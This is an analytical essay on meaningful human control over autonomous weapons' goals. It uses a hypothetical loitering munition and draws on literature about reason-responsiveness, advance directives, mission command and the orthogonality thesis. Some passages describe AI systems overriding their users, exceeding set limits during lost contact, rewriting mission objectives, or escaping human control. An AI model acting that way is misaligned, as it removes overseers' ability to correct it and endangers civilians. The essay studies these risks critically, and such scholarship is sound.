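Several people usually have reasons that a weapon could respond to, and these reasons can conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order such reasons by how close they are to the behaviour they explain, using cars as their example. A society's values and norms, which governments express in law, are the most distant. A person's plans, such as driving home, are nearer, and immediate intentions, such as steering right, are the nearest. Distant reasons are usually more complex and further in time from the behaviour, and they take effect through nearer ones. Only the relative order matters, so a rover on Mars that turns 14 minutes after someone on Earth decides to turn it is still following an immediate intention.

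The scale fits the goals involved in using a weapon quite well. The law and a government's political aim are at the far end, followed by commander's intent, the mission, and an operator's decision to strike one vehicle now. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also point out that people often have a distant reason without any near ones. A train passenger plans to reach a city but has no intentions about the train's speed. Much like the passenger, a commander who wants a valley clear by dawn has no intentions about the munition's flight path.

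Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a lorry. The car responded well to the driver's immediate intentions, and would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not follow that intention because it detected neither the lorry nor that he was unready to take over. They conclude that more human intervention doesn't always mean more meaningful control. Better automation can increase control if it makes the system more responsive to distant reasons. By this argument, a munition that ranked vehicles by their threat to the crossing would be under better control than one that responded to every keystroke but had no information about the crossing. This is plausible, provided the software represents the commander's purpose correctly.

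When reasons conflict, they suggest a simple policy as an illustration:

1. Respond to an immediate reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most immediate.

In one example, a tired driver named John wants to pass the scene of an accident without stopping. His car overrides him and pulls over because the legal duty to help is a more distant reason than his plan to get home.

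In a weapon, this policy would be an improvement because it would let the commander's purpose override the engineers' nearest-first rule, but it could also go badly wrong. If the operator noticed a bus beside one of the vehicles and ordered the munition to stop, the order would conflict with the plan to destroy four vehicles, so software that followed the policy literally would carry on. The legal duty to spare civilians is more distant than the plan and should prevail, but the software would have to identify this duty as the reason for the order. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other policies are possible and that society should decide which reasons prevail. For weapons, a safer policy would treat orders to attack and orders to stop differently, so that an authorised person could halt an attack regardless of the software's assessment.

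They also reply to the objection that machines can't understand reasons well enough to spot such conflicts. In their account, the "system" includes people, rules and surroundings as well as the device, so a person can do the tracking instead of the munition, as when a staff officer notices that the ranking rule doesn't suit the mission and changes it.

### Should every weapon meet the same standard?

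In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) base their requirements for human control on the reasons for wanting it. Autonomous weapons may break the law of armed conflict, so a human must act as a fail-safe to prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. The weapons may also create an accountability gap, so human control must secure the legal conditions for holding someone responsible. Finally, human dignity requires a moral agent to make any decision that affects the life, bodily integrity or property of people in war, including combatants.

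All three roles apply to goals, though the first must cover more than malfunctions. A munition that attacks the wrong four vehicles under a nearest-first rule has not malfunctioned, so a person who watches only for malfunctions would have no reason to stop it. The third role arguably matters even more at the level of the mission because, before any strike, somebody has to decide that opening the valley is worth killing the vehicles' crews.

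Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single formula for human control fits every weapon. They consider the Dutch government's reliance on control at the planning stage too loose for a loitering weapon, because the conditions that justified its launch can change while it searches. But a strict rule for all weapons would also restrict systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level 1, a person selects the targets and starts every attack. At level 2, software suggests targets and a person chooses among them. Levels 3 to 5 are the arrangements already described for the munition: an operator approves each attack, an operator supervises and can override, or the software attacks alone on a mission that people defined when they activated it.

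By default, every weapon would have to meet level 1 or 2. States could agree internationally on exceptions, written as if-then rules. The conditions would cover what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, including whether it learns, loiters or acts in a swarm. Level 4 might be acceptable for a purely defensive system, and level 3 for targets that people had already chosen during planning. The munition in the example would stay at the default because it is offensive, loiters, and looks for crewed vehicles whose positions nobody knew at launch.

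This case for varying the requirements is persuasive, but all five levels describe who picks the targets. The mission appears only at level 5, where it is already settled. Two weapons at level 2 could differ greatly in who decided what they were for. The same if-then approach could apply to goals, with stricter rules where software has more room to interpret a mission. A language model that can propose blocking a road would then need closer control than a planner that can only choose a route.

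### Five requirements for control over goals

None of these authors offers a list for goals in particular, but five requirements follow from their work.

1. A person with the authority to do so sets the goals and their order of priority. The early accounts take this for granted. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, make it explicit: people must hold "the power to define goals", which should not emerge independently from algorithms.
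2. The goals reach the machine in a form it can follow faithfully. This is the tracking condition, so different goals should lead to different behaviour.
3. Whoever sets the goals knows the likely effects, both on civilians and on the purpose of the mission.
4. Someone can revise or end the goals while it still makes a difference, as Roff and Moyes require when a user's goal changes.
5. An identifiable person understands the weapon well enough to answer for the result and knows that he or she will have to. This is the tracing condition.

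The fourth requirement has to allow for weapons that, like Horowitz and Scharre's thrown rock, cannot be controlled after release. A missile that flies for thirty seconds can rarely be given a new goal, but its original goal is also unlikely to go out of date in that time. A munition that searches for two hours runs a real risk of pursuing an outdated goal.

The munition can pass or fail this test without any change to the aircraft. In the earlier case, the two most dangerous of the six matching vehicles are at the far end of the square. In the first version, staff officers read the engineers' documentation, find the nearest-first rule and replace it with a ranking by distance from the transport route. An operator supervises the flight and can stop any attack. In the second version, the factory setting stays, and an operator looks at a picture of each vehicle and approves each strike. During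 the night, headquarters cancels the crossing.

| Requirement | First version: passes | Second version: fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The commander approves the new ranking | An engineer's old rule sets the priorities |
| Faithful form | In simulation, moving the transport route changes which vehicles the munition attacks | It attacks the nearest vehicles wherever the route runs |
| Known effects | Staff have studied error rates and removed a strip of the square that contains flats | The commander wrongly believes that the software picks the most dangerous vehicles |
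| Revision | Headquarters tells the operator about the cancellation, and the operator recalls the munition | The operator can only approve or reject single strikes, and hears nothing of the cancellation |
| Responsible person | The commander knows how the ranking works and has accepted responsibility for it | The engineers expected the commander to check the ranking, and the commander didn't know it existed |

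In the second version, the operator correctly approves strikes on four genuine air-defence vehicles, and their crews die for a crossing nobody intends to make. Yet Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale places this version at level 3, which involves more human control than the first version's level 4. They would reject the first version too, because they contemplate level 4 only for defensive systems. Roff and Moyes would ask whether the first version's four strikes form a single attack.

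### Is the concept too vague to guide design?

Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, acknowledged that different actors used the phrase in different ways. Critics consider this a serious defect. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, report complaints that the concept is ill-defined, ignores the context in which systems operate and gives designers no concrete guidance. The five requirements could also be called ill-defined, since "faithfully" and "likely" are matters of degree.

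Roff and Moyes reply that the word "meaningful" only indicates that policymakers still have to work out what form of control is necessary. Amoroso and Tamburrini see "constructive ambiguity" as useful in diplomacy because it may help governments with different positions find common ground. These are decent answers for a negotiator, but they don't help an engineer decide what to put on an operator's screen.

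Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to give engineers something more usable. They turned tracking and tracing into four properties that a team can work on throughout a system's life:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions in which an automated car can drive itself. The moral version adds where it ought to operate, much as a hammer can injure someone but shouldn't be used for that. For the munition, it would separate the places where the sensor works from the places where anyone should send it.
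- People and AI have compatible representations of the situation. A commander who thinks "most dangerous first" while the software ranks by distance does not have this.
- A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system. An operator who can only approve or reject strikes should not take the blame for an outdated mission.
- There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their responsibility. A record of who chose the ranking rule, and when, would be one such link.

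These properties would have exposed most of what went wrong in the second version of the example. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software, so it is unclear how well they would work in a weapons programme.

In a 2025 review of the field, Liu and Xu wrote that meaningful human control still had no universally accepted definition and remained a mainly academic concept. They proposed matching control to risk. AI could decide routine matters alone and propose decisions of moderate risk under human supervision. In high-risk uses, in which they include autonomous weapons, AI would only support a human who makes the final decision. This proposal is clear but offers little help with designing an autonomous weapon, because a weapon that leaves every final decision to a human is not autonomous under the usual definition.

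Their demand that human corrections take effect is more useful here. If a doctor overrules a diagnostic program, for example, the doctor's result must stand. For the munition, a tester could change the ranking and check that the order of attack changes with it.

Much of the detailed work still concerns cars, including Suryana's *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), a Delft dissertation.

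The critics are right that nobody has set thresholds for meaningful human control, but that alone doesn't make the concept useless. The law of armed conflict forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, and armed forces still train officers to apply the rule. However, they have decades of practice with that rule and no comparable experience with controlling a machine's goals.

Some failures are easy to find even without agreed thresholds. A test team can change only the purpose of a simulated mission and see whether the weapon attacks different vehicles. The nearest-first rule would fail this test immediately. A better ranking might pass in 95% or 99.9% of trials, and engineers can measure the rate. Someone must still decide whether 95% makes the risk acceptable, and Roff and Moyes are right to call such choices political.

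## Is it enough to set the goals before launch?

The version of the munition that met all five requirements had an operator, who could recall it when headquarters cancelled the crossing. If the army switches off the radio link, or the enemy jams it, people can influence the munition only by choosing its purpose, ranking rule, target profile, area and time limit before launch. Some philosophers and military researchers think that choosing these well is enough control. Their opponents want a person to be able to judge the situation while the weapon is searching, because the facts that justified the launch may no longer hold.

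### Control by setting limits

In July 2018, a guest author on the ICRC's law and policy blog argued that autonomous weapons don't take decisions away from people, because people wrote the instructions the weapons run. On this view, a commander chooses between having someone decide "live" and having a computer carry out a decision process that someone defined earlier. The author conceded that some legal duties, such as cancelling an attack when circumstances change, may still need a good deal of direct human involvement.

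The fact that people write the software is little evidence of human control over goals. Engineers wrote the nearest-first rule, but the commander who launched the munition had never heard of it.

Wood (2026) makes a better argument in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* by focusing on the person who launches the weapon. Human Rights Watch has demanded human control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Wood replies that this would rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades, and perhaps any munition that scatters several warheads. Weapons that find their own targets are even older. The American "Fido" torpedo, which homed in on the sound of German U-boats, entered combat in May 1943, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank.

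Wood then shows how much a person can settle in advance. A weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. A commander can rule out more by choosing when and where to use the weapon. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or tractors. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when tanks may be out but farmers are very unlikely to be. The commander can also tighten the target profile, for example by requiring a match from several sensors or loading a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must not strike.

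Borrowing terms from Sean Welsh, Wood argues that people must be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but need not be in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. A commander who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square, and understands the weapon well enough to use it for that, extends their will through it. Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading", in which a person approves targets recommended by software that they trust more than their own judgement. That person may authorise every strike without controlling any of them. The contrast is persuasive, and it fits the operator who approved four strikes under a ranking rule that nobody had checked.

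Wood's argument holds only if the user is competent and acts in good faith, the limits on area and time are narrow, and the weapon does not learn in the field. The weapon doesn't have to track its user's reasons. Wood points out that a thermostat's owner still controls it even though it has no information about a visitor's illness.

The argument's weakness is that this kind of control guarantees little. For Wood, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but is using it negligently. A commander can therefore have meaningful control over a weapon despite having done far too little before launching it. Wood accepts this and relies on the law to separate acceptable launches from unacceptable ones. The argument is a good answer to the charge that nobody controls an unsupervised weapon, but it doesn't show that goals set two hours ago are still good enough.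 That depends on how well the commander could foresee those two hours.

### Command instead of supervision

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a formal way to do this thinking early and record who did it. Some autonomous systems act faster than people can react. Others do almost nothing for long periods, so that their operators stop paying attention, and a swarm has too many members for one person to follow. Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. An "advance control directive" would work roughly like this:

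1. A commander, lawyers and technical experts rehearse the mission in simulation. They slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones until a person can follow each decision.
2. They write the directive. It covers the system's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what.
3. A commander who knows the system intimately signs it, and more senior commanders accept ultimate responsibility.
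4. During the mission, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and takes only actions that the directive authorises.
5. When contact resumes, the commander receives a record of what it did.

For the munition, a directive could set the ranking rule, exclude the strip of the square that contains flats, and require the software to break off the attack if it detected a bus near a target. A court could also examine the directive. Devitt claims only that a weapon whose use is justified should have a directive, not that having one makes any particular weapon acceptable.

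Devitt admits there is plenty of evidence of medical directives failing to improve the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and discussing every possibility beforehand is very hard. Devitt suggests that machines may be easier to plan for because people can restrict what they do. But they are harder to plan for in one respect. Doctors and relatives can read a care directive at the bedside and ask what the patient would have wanted in a situation that nobody foresaw, but nobody can interpret the munition's instructions this way once the link is off.

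*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command, the military practice of leading through commander's intent. It argues that constant supervision defeats the point of autonomy and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. The commander would instead tell the machine the intent, the priorities, the limits on its authority and when it must report back. The machine could then divide up the task and delegate parts of it to other machines. Accountability would depend more on testing, training and the chain of command than on one operator's ability to intervene.

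They illustrate this with a fictional rescue. A commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to hospital, to put concealment above speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds only 2–3%, so it needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle's request for guidance fails to get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves when the request finally arrives.

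Few people would object to that detour, because the vehicle was trying to save a life and the limit it exceeded concerned travel time. A munition with the same freedom could follow its most important remaining target into the strip with the flats and attack while the link was down, because the purpose of the mission favoured an attack. On Wood's account, the commander's control consists largely of limits such as the edge of the permitted area, so software that may cross that edge for the mission's sake undermines that control. Devitt's directive would not allow it either. Hepworth and colleagues want legal and ethical guardrails. For a weapon, though, someone would have to specify which limits the software may relax, such as a route, and which it may never relax, such as the area, the target profile and the number of strikes.

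### What can change after launch

Both sides of a proportionality judgement, civilian harm and military advantage, can change while the munition searches. A family may stop its car beside one of the vehicles. Headquarters may cancel the crossing, in which case destroying the vehicles would achieve much less but endanger civilians just as much.

Defenders of advance control reply that the law judges what the attacker could expect. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Wood notes that the law even permits attacks that the attacker knows will harm civilians, provided they meet the tests of distinction, precaution and proportionality. These rules govern how people use weapons, so they don't require the weapon itself to weigh anything. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) discusses a child who is killed after walking into a building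 that someone has already fired at. For most of history, people have regarded such a death as terrible but not immoral, provided the person fired competently. Devitt adds that, unlike an ordinary shell, a weapon able to abort by itself might save the child.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality* (Roff, 2015) summarises the argument of critics of autonomous weapons that proportionality depends on context and requires judgement that machines will lack for the foreseeable future. Even if that prediction is wrong, part of the objection still holds, because a machine can weigh only the facts it has. If headquarters cancels the crossing while the link is off, the munition cannot detect that the attack has lost most of its value.

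The comparison with ordinary shells also gets weaker as the search gets longer. Nobody can call off a shell in flight, even when the duty of precaution might otherwise require it. A two-hour search leaves plenty of time to call off the attack, but whether anyone can do so depends partly on whether the army chooses to keep the communication link. The army may have good reasons to cut it, such as hiding from the enemy, but the commander then has to justify that choice as well as the launch. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

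Devitt also quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that a person deciding to use lethal force must be well informed and have enough time to deliberate. Both conditions are hard to meet at once. People have time before launch but lack the latest facts, while an operator with a good link during the mission may have the facts but only seconds to consider them.

### A machine that writes its own target list

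In all these cases, a person has at least named the type of target. *The Strategic Robot Problem* (Roff, 2014) considers machines that would do this too. Military staff choose which lawful targets to attack by working from a campaign's objectives to a target list, through several stages of analysis and approval. Roff argues that making such a list is "inherently strategic", and that delegating it to a machine would undermine command and make people redundant.

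To decide whether a bridge behind the valley belongs on the target list, software would need a representation of the military plan, the government's aims and what the government would sacrifice for them. Destroying the bridge would delay enemy reinforcements. But the army may need it for its own advance next week, or the government may want it intact because it hopes for a ceasefire and the town across the river depends on it. Sensors can't detect any of this. If people supply all this information, they have done much of the strategic work themselves; otherwise, the software will rank targets by assumptions that nobody approved.

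This is a strong argument against giving a weapon a broad purpose, but it hardly applies to a weapon that attacks one type of vehicle in one square, because people have already made the strategic decisions. Wood's position is closer to Roff's than it may seem, and Wood quotes Roff's later remark that meaningful human control concerns "processes and rules created, instituted, and governed by humans". Roff's argument counts more heavily against the proposal by Hepworth and colleagues that a machine should receive an intent and break it down into tasks, because telling a weapon to "open the valley" in effect tells it to write a target list.

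### Why a commander can trust a lieutenant with more

Commanders have always given broad orders to soldiers who will be out of contact. When a lieutenant is ordered to open the valley by dawn, nobody concludes that the commander has lost control. MacIntosh (2014), who defends autonomous weapons, holds that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from other deployments. Whether that is right depends on what makes it reasonable to give the lieutenant so much freedom.

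Shared understanding is part of the answer. The lieutenant knows what the crossing is for, and what an army is for, without reading it in the order. Hepworth and colleagues think a machine can have a "functional" version of this understanding. They rate shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative as applicable to machines, whereas Bunker's earlier assessment gave each a mixed answer. They clearly rule out only mutual trust, because a machine can't trust the commander in return. But they base the higher ratings partly on a fictional rescue scenario they wrote, and they acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured machines' understanding in human-machine teams.

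Soldiers also use judgement that goes beyond their orders and even beyond the law. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former soldier, about a little Afghan girl who herded goats around his sniper team while reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers didn't shoot her. A machine instructed to attack combatants might have shot her, perhaps lawfully. Engineers could add a rule about children, but only if someone had thought of the case beforehand.

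A soldier must refuse a clearly unlawful order. Engineers can make software block certain attacks, and the block may be more dependable than a frightened young soldier. But it protects civilians only from attacks its designers wanted to prevent. A commander intent on a crime may also be able to have the block removed, whereas a soldier can refuse without the commander's consent.

Finally, a court can punish the lieutenant, as well as a commander who knew or should have known about a subordinate's crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine can't commit a crime, so the court has to look at the commander's own decision to launch. Devitt writes that international courts have used the test of what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, and according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, this test still applies to algorithmic targeting. The test works well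 when the commander could foresee what the weapon would do, but badly in the scenario that opens Roff's *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots* (2011), where robots rewrite their mission objectives and fire on civilians.

Machines have the advantage that they don't panic, and defenders argue that they won't take revenge on civilians. But the analogy with a lieutenant fails where the case for advance control most depends on it. A broad order to a lieutenant is acceptable because of the lieutenant's understanding, judgement, independence and liability. A torpedo has none of these, and navies use torpedoes responsibly by giving them very narrow tasks. In these respects, the munition is much more like a torpedo than a lieutenant.

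### How far the limits can stretch

How narrow the task must be depends on how quickly the commander's information goes out of date. Suppose that, somewhere in the square, a civilian comes dangerously close to a matching vehicle on average once every 20 hours, at random times. The chance that this happens at least once in T hours is 1 − e^(−T/20). If civilians and vehicles are spread evenly, a quarter of the area has a quarter as many of these encounters. In a square that contains a busy town, there might be two an hour. These rates are invented, but they show how duration, area and civilian presence combine:

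| Where the munition searches | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the remote square | 0.2% | 2.5% | 26% |
| The whole remote square | 0.8% | 9.5% | 70% |
| A square with a busy town | 28% | 98% | Almost 100% |

An encounter won't necessarily lead to a death, because the munition may be far away or never attack that vehicle. The figures give the probability that a picture of the square showing no civilians near the targets will become inaccurate during the search.

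Goals and limits set in advance are enough for ten minutes over the remote square, provided the commander knows the weapon and has a recent picture of the area. Two hours is a harder case, but it may be defensible at night, over a smaller area and with a strict target profile, and Wood's methods would reduce the risk further. Goals and limits set in advance are not enough over the town, even for ten minutes. A person would have to check the surroundings before each strike, or the munition would have to stay away. A 24-hour search without contact is hard to justify even in the remote square.

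Searching a smaller area doesn't reduce the risk that the munition will attack after the crossing has been cancelled, because the commander's purpose can lapse wherever the search takes place. Only a shorter search or a working link reduces that risk. The army could program the munition to leave the square every twenty minutes and return only if it receives a fresh order. Lost contact would then end the mission, whereas the vehicle in the rescue story carried on without an answer. The army would miss some targets as a result, and an enemy who could jam the link could stop the attacks.

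## Would a more capable weapon choose better goals?

A commander has to keep an unsupervised munition's task narrow because its software can't notice that the reasons for the mission have changed. Better software might seem to solve this. If a weapon could follow the wider battle, work out that headquarters had cancelled the crossing and pick a more useful task, an army might be tempted to let it choose its own goals. The main argument against doing so is short:

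1. How well a system achieves goals does not determine which goals it has.
2. A wrong goal does more harm in a more capable system.
3. Therefore, growing capability is no reason to hand goal-setting to a machine.

Premise 1 is capability-goal separation, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. As an example of premise 2, an upgrade might let the munition hit four vehicles instead of two. If the nearest-first rule picks the wrong vehicles, the upgrade doubles the number of crews killed needlessly.

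But if the rule picks the right vehicles, the upgrade also doubles the benefit, so premise 2 alone doesn't establish the conclusion. Suppose a mission brings a benefit B if its goal is right and does harm H if its goal is wrong, and the goal is wrong with probability p. The mission's expected value is (1 − p)B − pH, which equals B − p(B + H). If a person picks a wrong goal with probability p₁ and a machine does so with probability p₂, and the same weapon then carries out the goal, the expected value is higher by (p₂ − p₁)(B + H) when the person chooses. Greater capability increases B and H, so it increases the expected loss from leaving the choice to whichever of the two is wrong more often, but it doesn't determine which one that is. The conclusion therefore depends on whether capability by itself makes p₂ smaller, which is a dispute about premise 1.

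### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in theory have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. He pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point stands for a possible agent. Under this thesis, an extremely intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

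Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man could still be a superb planner, and therefore intelligent in this sense.

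David Hume held that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn any moral fact without being motivated to act on it, which would support the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have desires strong enough to override a motivating belief, it might become highly intelligent without acquiring such beliefs, or it might work without anything like human beliefs and desires.

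The fullest defence is Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, which begins by conceding that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent whose goal is to become much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't function if it takes twenty years to check what its goal is. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as those goals are not too complex to be feasible and don't refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence.

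The defence starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but one can imagine an agent with similarly unlimited resources designing a smaller, physically possible machine to pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that, for some goal G, this would fail, that neither reinforcement training nor evolution could produce an efficient agent with goal G, and that a human society with huge resources, a million years and a strong motive could not build one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

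For machines that people might actually build, Armstrong defends a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's possible final goals. Armstrong points to the range of human motives, from religious saints to serial killers, and argues that engineers who could build a human-level AI at all could probably give it any goal that some human has had. Armstrong doesn't consider this a proof.

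Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the explosion because people will die, and Armstrong asks in the paper whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. By the paper's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The loitering munition passes because it ends up diving at an air-defence vehicle wherever it begins its search. Adding intelligence would make the dive harder to evade, but would not by itself give the munition the goal of diving only when the attack is worth making.

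### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, separates two versions. The weak form holds that for any achievable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated. Neither form implies anything about how often engineers would build such an agent. According to Arbital, the thesis matters because it supports the practical claims that people can build an AI with good goals and that, if they try and fail, the AI will not correct the mistake on its own.

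Engineers choose a weapon's goals deliberately, and usually get something close to what they intended rather than a random pick from all possible goals. Armstrong accepts this and says that the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals. Designers may also install exactly the goal they intended and then discover that they wanted something else, as the engineers of the nearest-first rule might. So if premise 1 is true, a machine's intelligence alone doesn't justify confidence in its goals, but testing, careful training or a long record in service still could.

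A more important limit is that the orthogonality thesis covers only final goals. Most goals in a military operation, such as destroying the vehicles, are means to something else. If software has a correct account of the commander's purpose, greater capability should help it choose which four of the six vehicles to attack. In this sense, a more capable weapon would choose better goals, and using the thesis to argue against a better ranking program would be misleading.

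The purpose a commander states is never complete. In the roadblock example, the commander had said nothing about letting civilians leave. A more capable planner will find more ways to achieve the stated purpose, including more that sacrifice something unstated. Deciding how much risk to civilians a given delay to the enemy justifies is a decision about goals, even though it comes up while choosing how to achieve them.

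The thesis also applies to human intelligence, so it doesn't support the idea that people's goals are good. Armstrong opens with a list of eminent scientists whose ethics ranged from Darwin's humanitarianism to Newton's vindictiveness, and includes Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare unit in the Second World War. Similarly, a brilliant general may serve an aggressor. In the formula above, p₁ is well above zero, and an argument based only on p₂ can't show that people should choose the goals. Showing that requires the reasons behind meaningful human control, such as legitimate authority and accountability.

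### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis in one sense but deny that it supports the conclusion most people draw from it, that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument for that conclusion from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think each premise is true under some reading of "intelligence", but that no single reading makes both true.

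In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means skill at reaching a given goal, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. But they argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and people, who have general intelligence, can step back from a task and reconsider it. An adult playing chess with a young child, for example, may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. If an AI can reconsider everything else about its situation, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't reconsider its goals.

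Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. On the usual account, the program can work out that it would win if it bribed its opponent, and that it should rob a bank to pay the bribe. Yet it never considers that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that hurting people counts against a plan. Müller and Cannon find this limit on what it can think arbitrary.

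Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose one battle in order to win the war. The munition is like a foot soldier with very few orders. The argument about weapons doesn't require the munition to be superintelligent or out of control, and Müller and Cannon also warn that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Their objection doesn't refute premises 1 and 2 for this kind of weapon.

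The argument applies more strongly to software that an army might put in command of a campaign. Nobody would let a machine set a campaign's goals unless it could reframe problems, and such a machine could presumably also examine its own goals. But the ability to reconsider a goal doesn't guarantee a better one. Some human generals have reflected carefully and then served terrible causes. Müller and Cannon show that defenders of the orthogonality thesis can't assume a generally intelligent machine would leave its goals alone, but they don't show what goals it would have after reflecting on them.

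### Moral knowledge and moral motivation

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* rejects the best-developed versions of the argument that a more capable machine might choose better goals. On this argument, a machine that surpasses people at every kind of reasoning should also surpass them at moral reasoning.

The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that the capacity to respond to evidence and the capacity to respond to moral considerations develop together, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If so, engineers could not easily remove a highly capable system's capacity to respond to moral considerations without damaging its other capacities. Railton claims only that the two capacities may be hard to separate, not that every superintelligence must be moral.

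Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from goals and is compatible with a link between intelligence and moral ability. A machine might write the best ethics papers ever and give perfect answers about what one ought to do without those answers affecting what it did. If its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no reason to adopt a better one, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips.

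A more technical argument combines three views about ethics. Moral realism holds that there are objective moral truths. The denial of moral scepticism holds that we can know them. Moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. Together they seem to imply that a superintelligence would know what is right and be motivated to do it. Specialists in metaethics take these views seriously. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism.

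Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but never feels any pull to follow it. An internalist can accept that such a professor could exist, but would say that the professor is not making sincere moral judgements. By the same standard, a machine could call killing wrong and still kill people, and the internalist would conclude only that it had not judged sincerely.

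The reply to Railton seems right for a machine built around one fixed final goal, but people revise even deep commitments. Dung suggests that humans may differ from such a machine because training by reward can set an AI's goal independently of its reasoning, as when a game-playing program circles endlessly to collect points. Dung leaves open whether engineers can train very broad abilities with any reward they choose, and whether systems trained in other ways have final goals at all. A language model that learns first from a vast amount of human writing and then from rewards is an unclear case.

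An army could still use software's ability to predict moral judgments without relying on that ability to motivate the software. Planning software that can predict which tasks a commander would find objectionable could flag the roadblock before anyone approved it. People would have to design the software to do this and check that it did.

### Arkin's claim is about conduct

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. People sometimes cite this as a reason to trust machines with more decisions, but whether it supports that conclusion depends on which decisions Arkin meant.

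Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself, feels no fear or anger, and can combine information from many sensors faster than a person. He also cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's medical command, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them. He expected robots to do better than these troops, though not to be perfect.

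The proposed mechanism was an "ethical governor", separate software between the robot's decision to fire and its weapon. It would allow lethal force only if the mission's instructions required it and no prohibition from the law of war or the rules of engagement applied. People would write both the instructions and the prohibitions.

The claim is therefore about conduct under goals that somebody has already set, and it is compatible with all three steps of the argument about capability. A munition with a perfect governor would break off its dive if a bus pulled up beside the target. It would still destroy four lawful targets to support a crossing that headquarters had cancelled, because the law of war does not forbid an attack merely for being pointless to the attacker. The survey shows how badly some soldiers behave, but that is not evidence that a governor would work.

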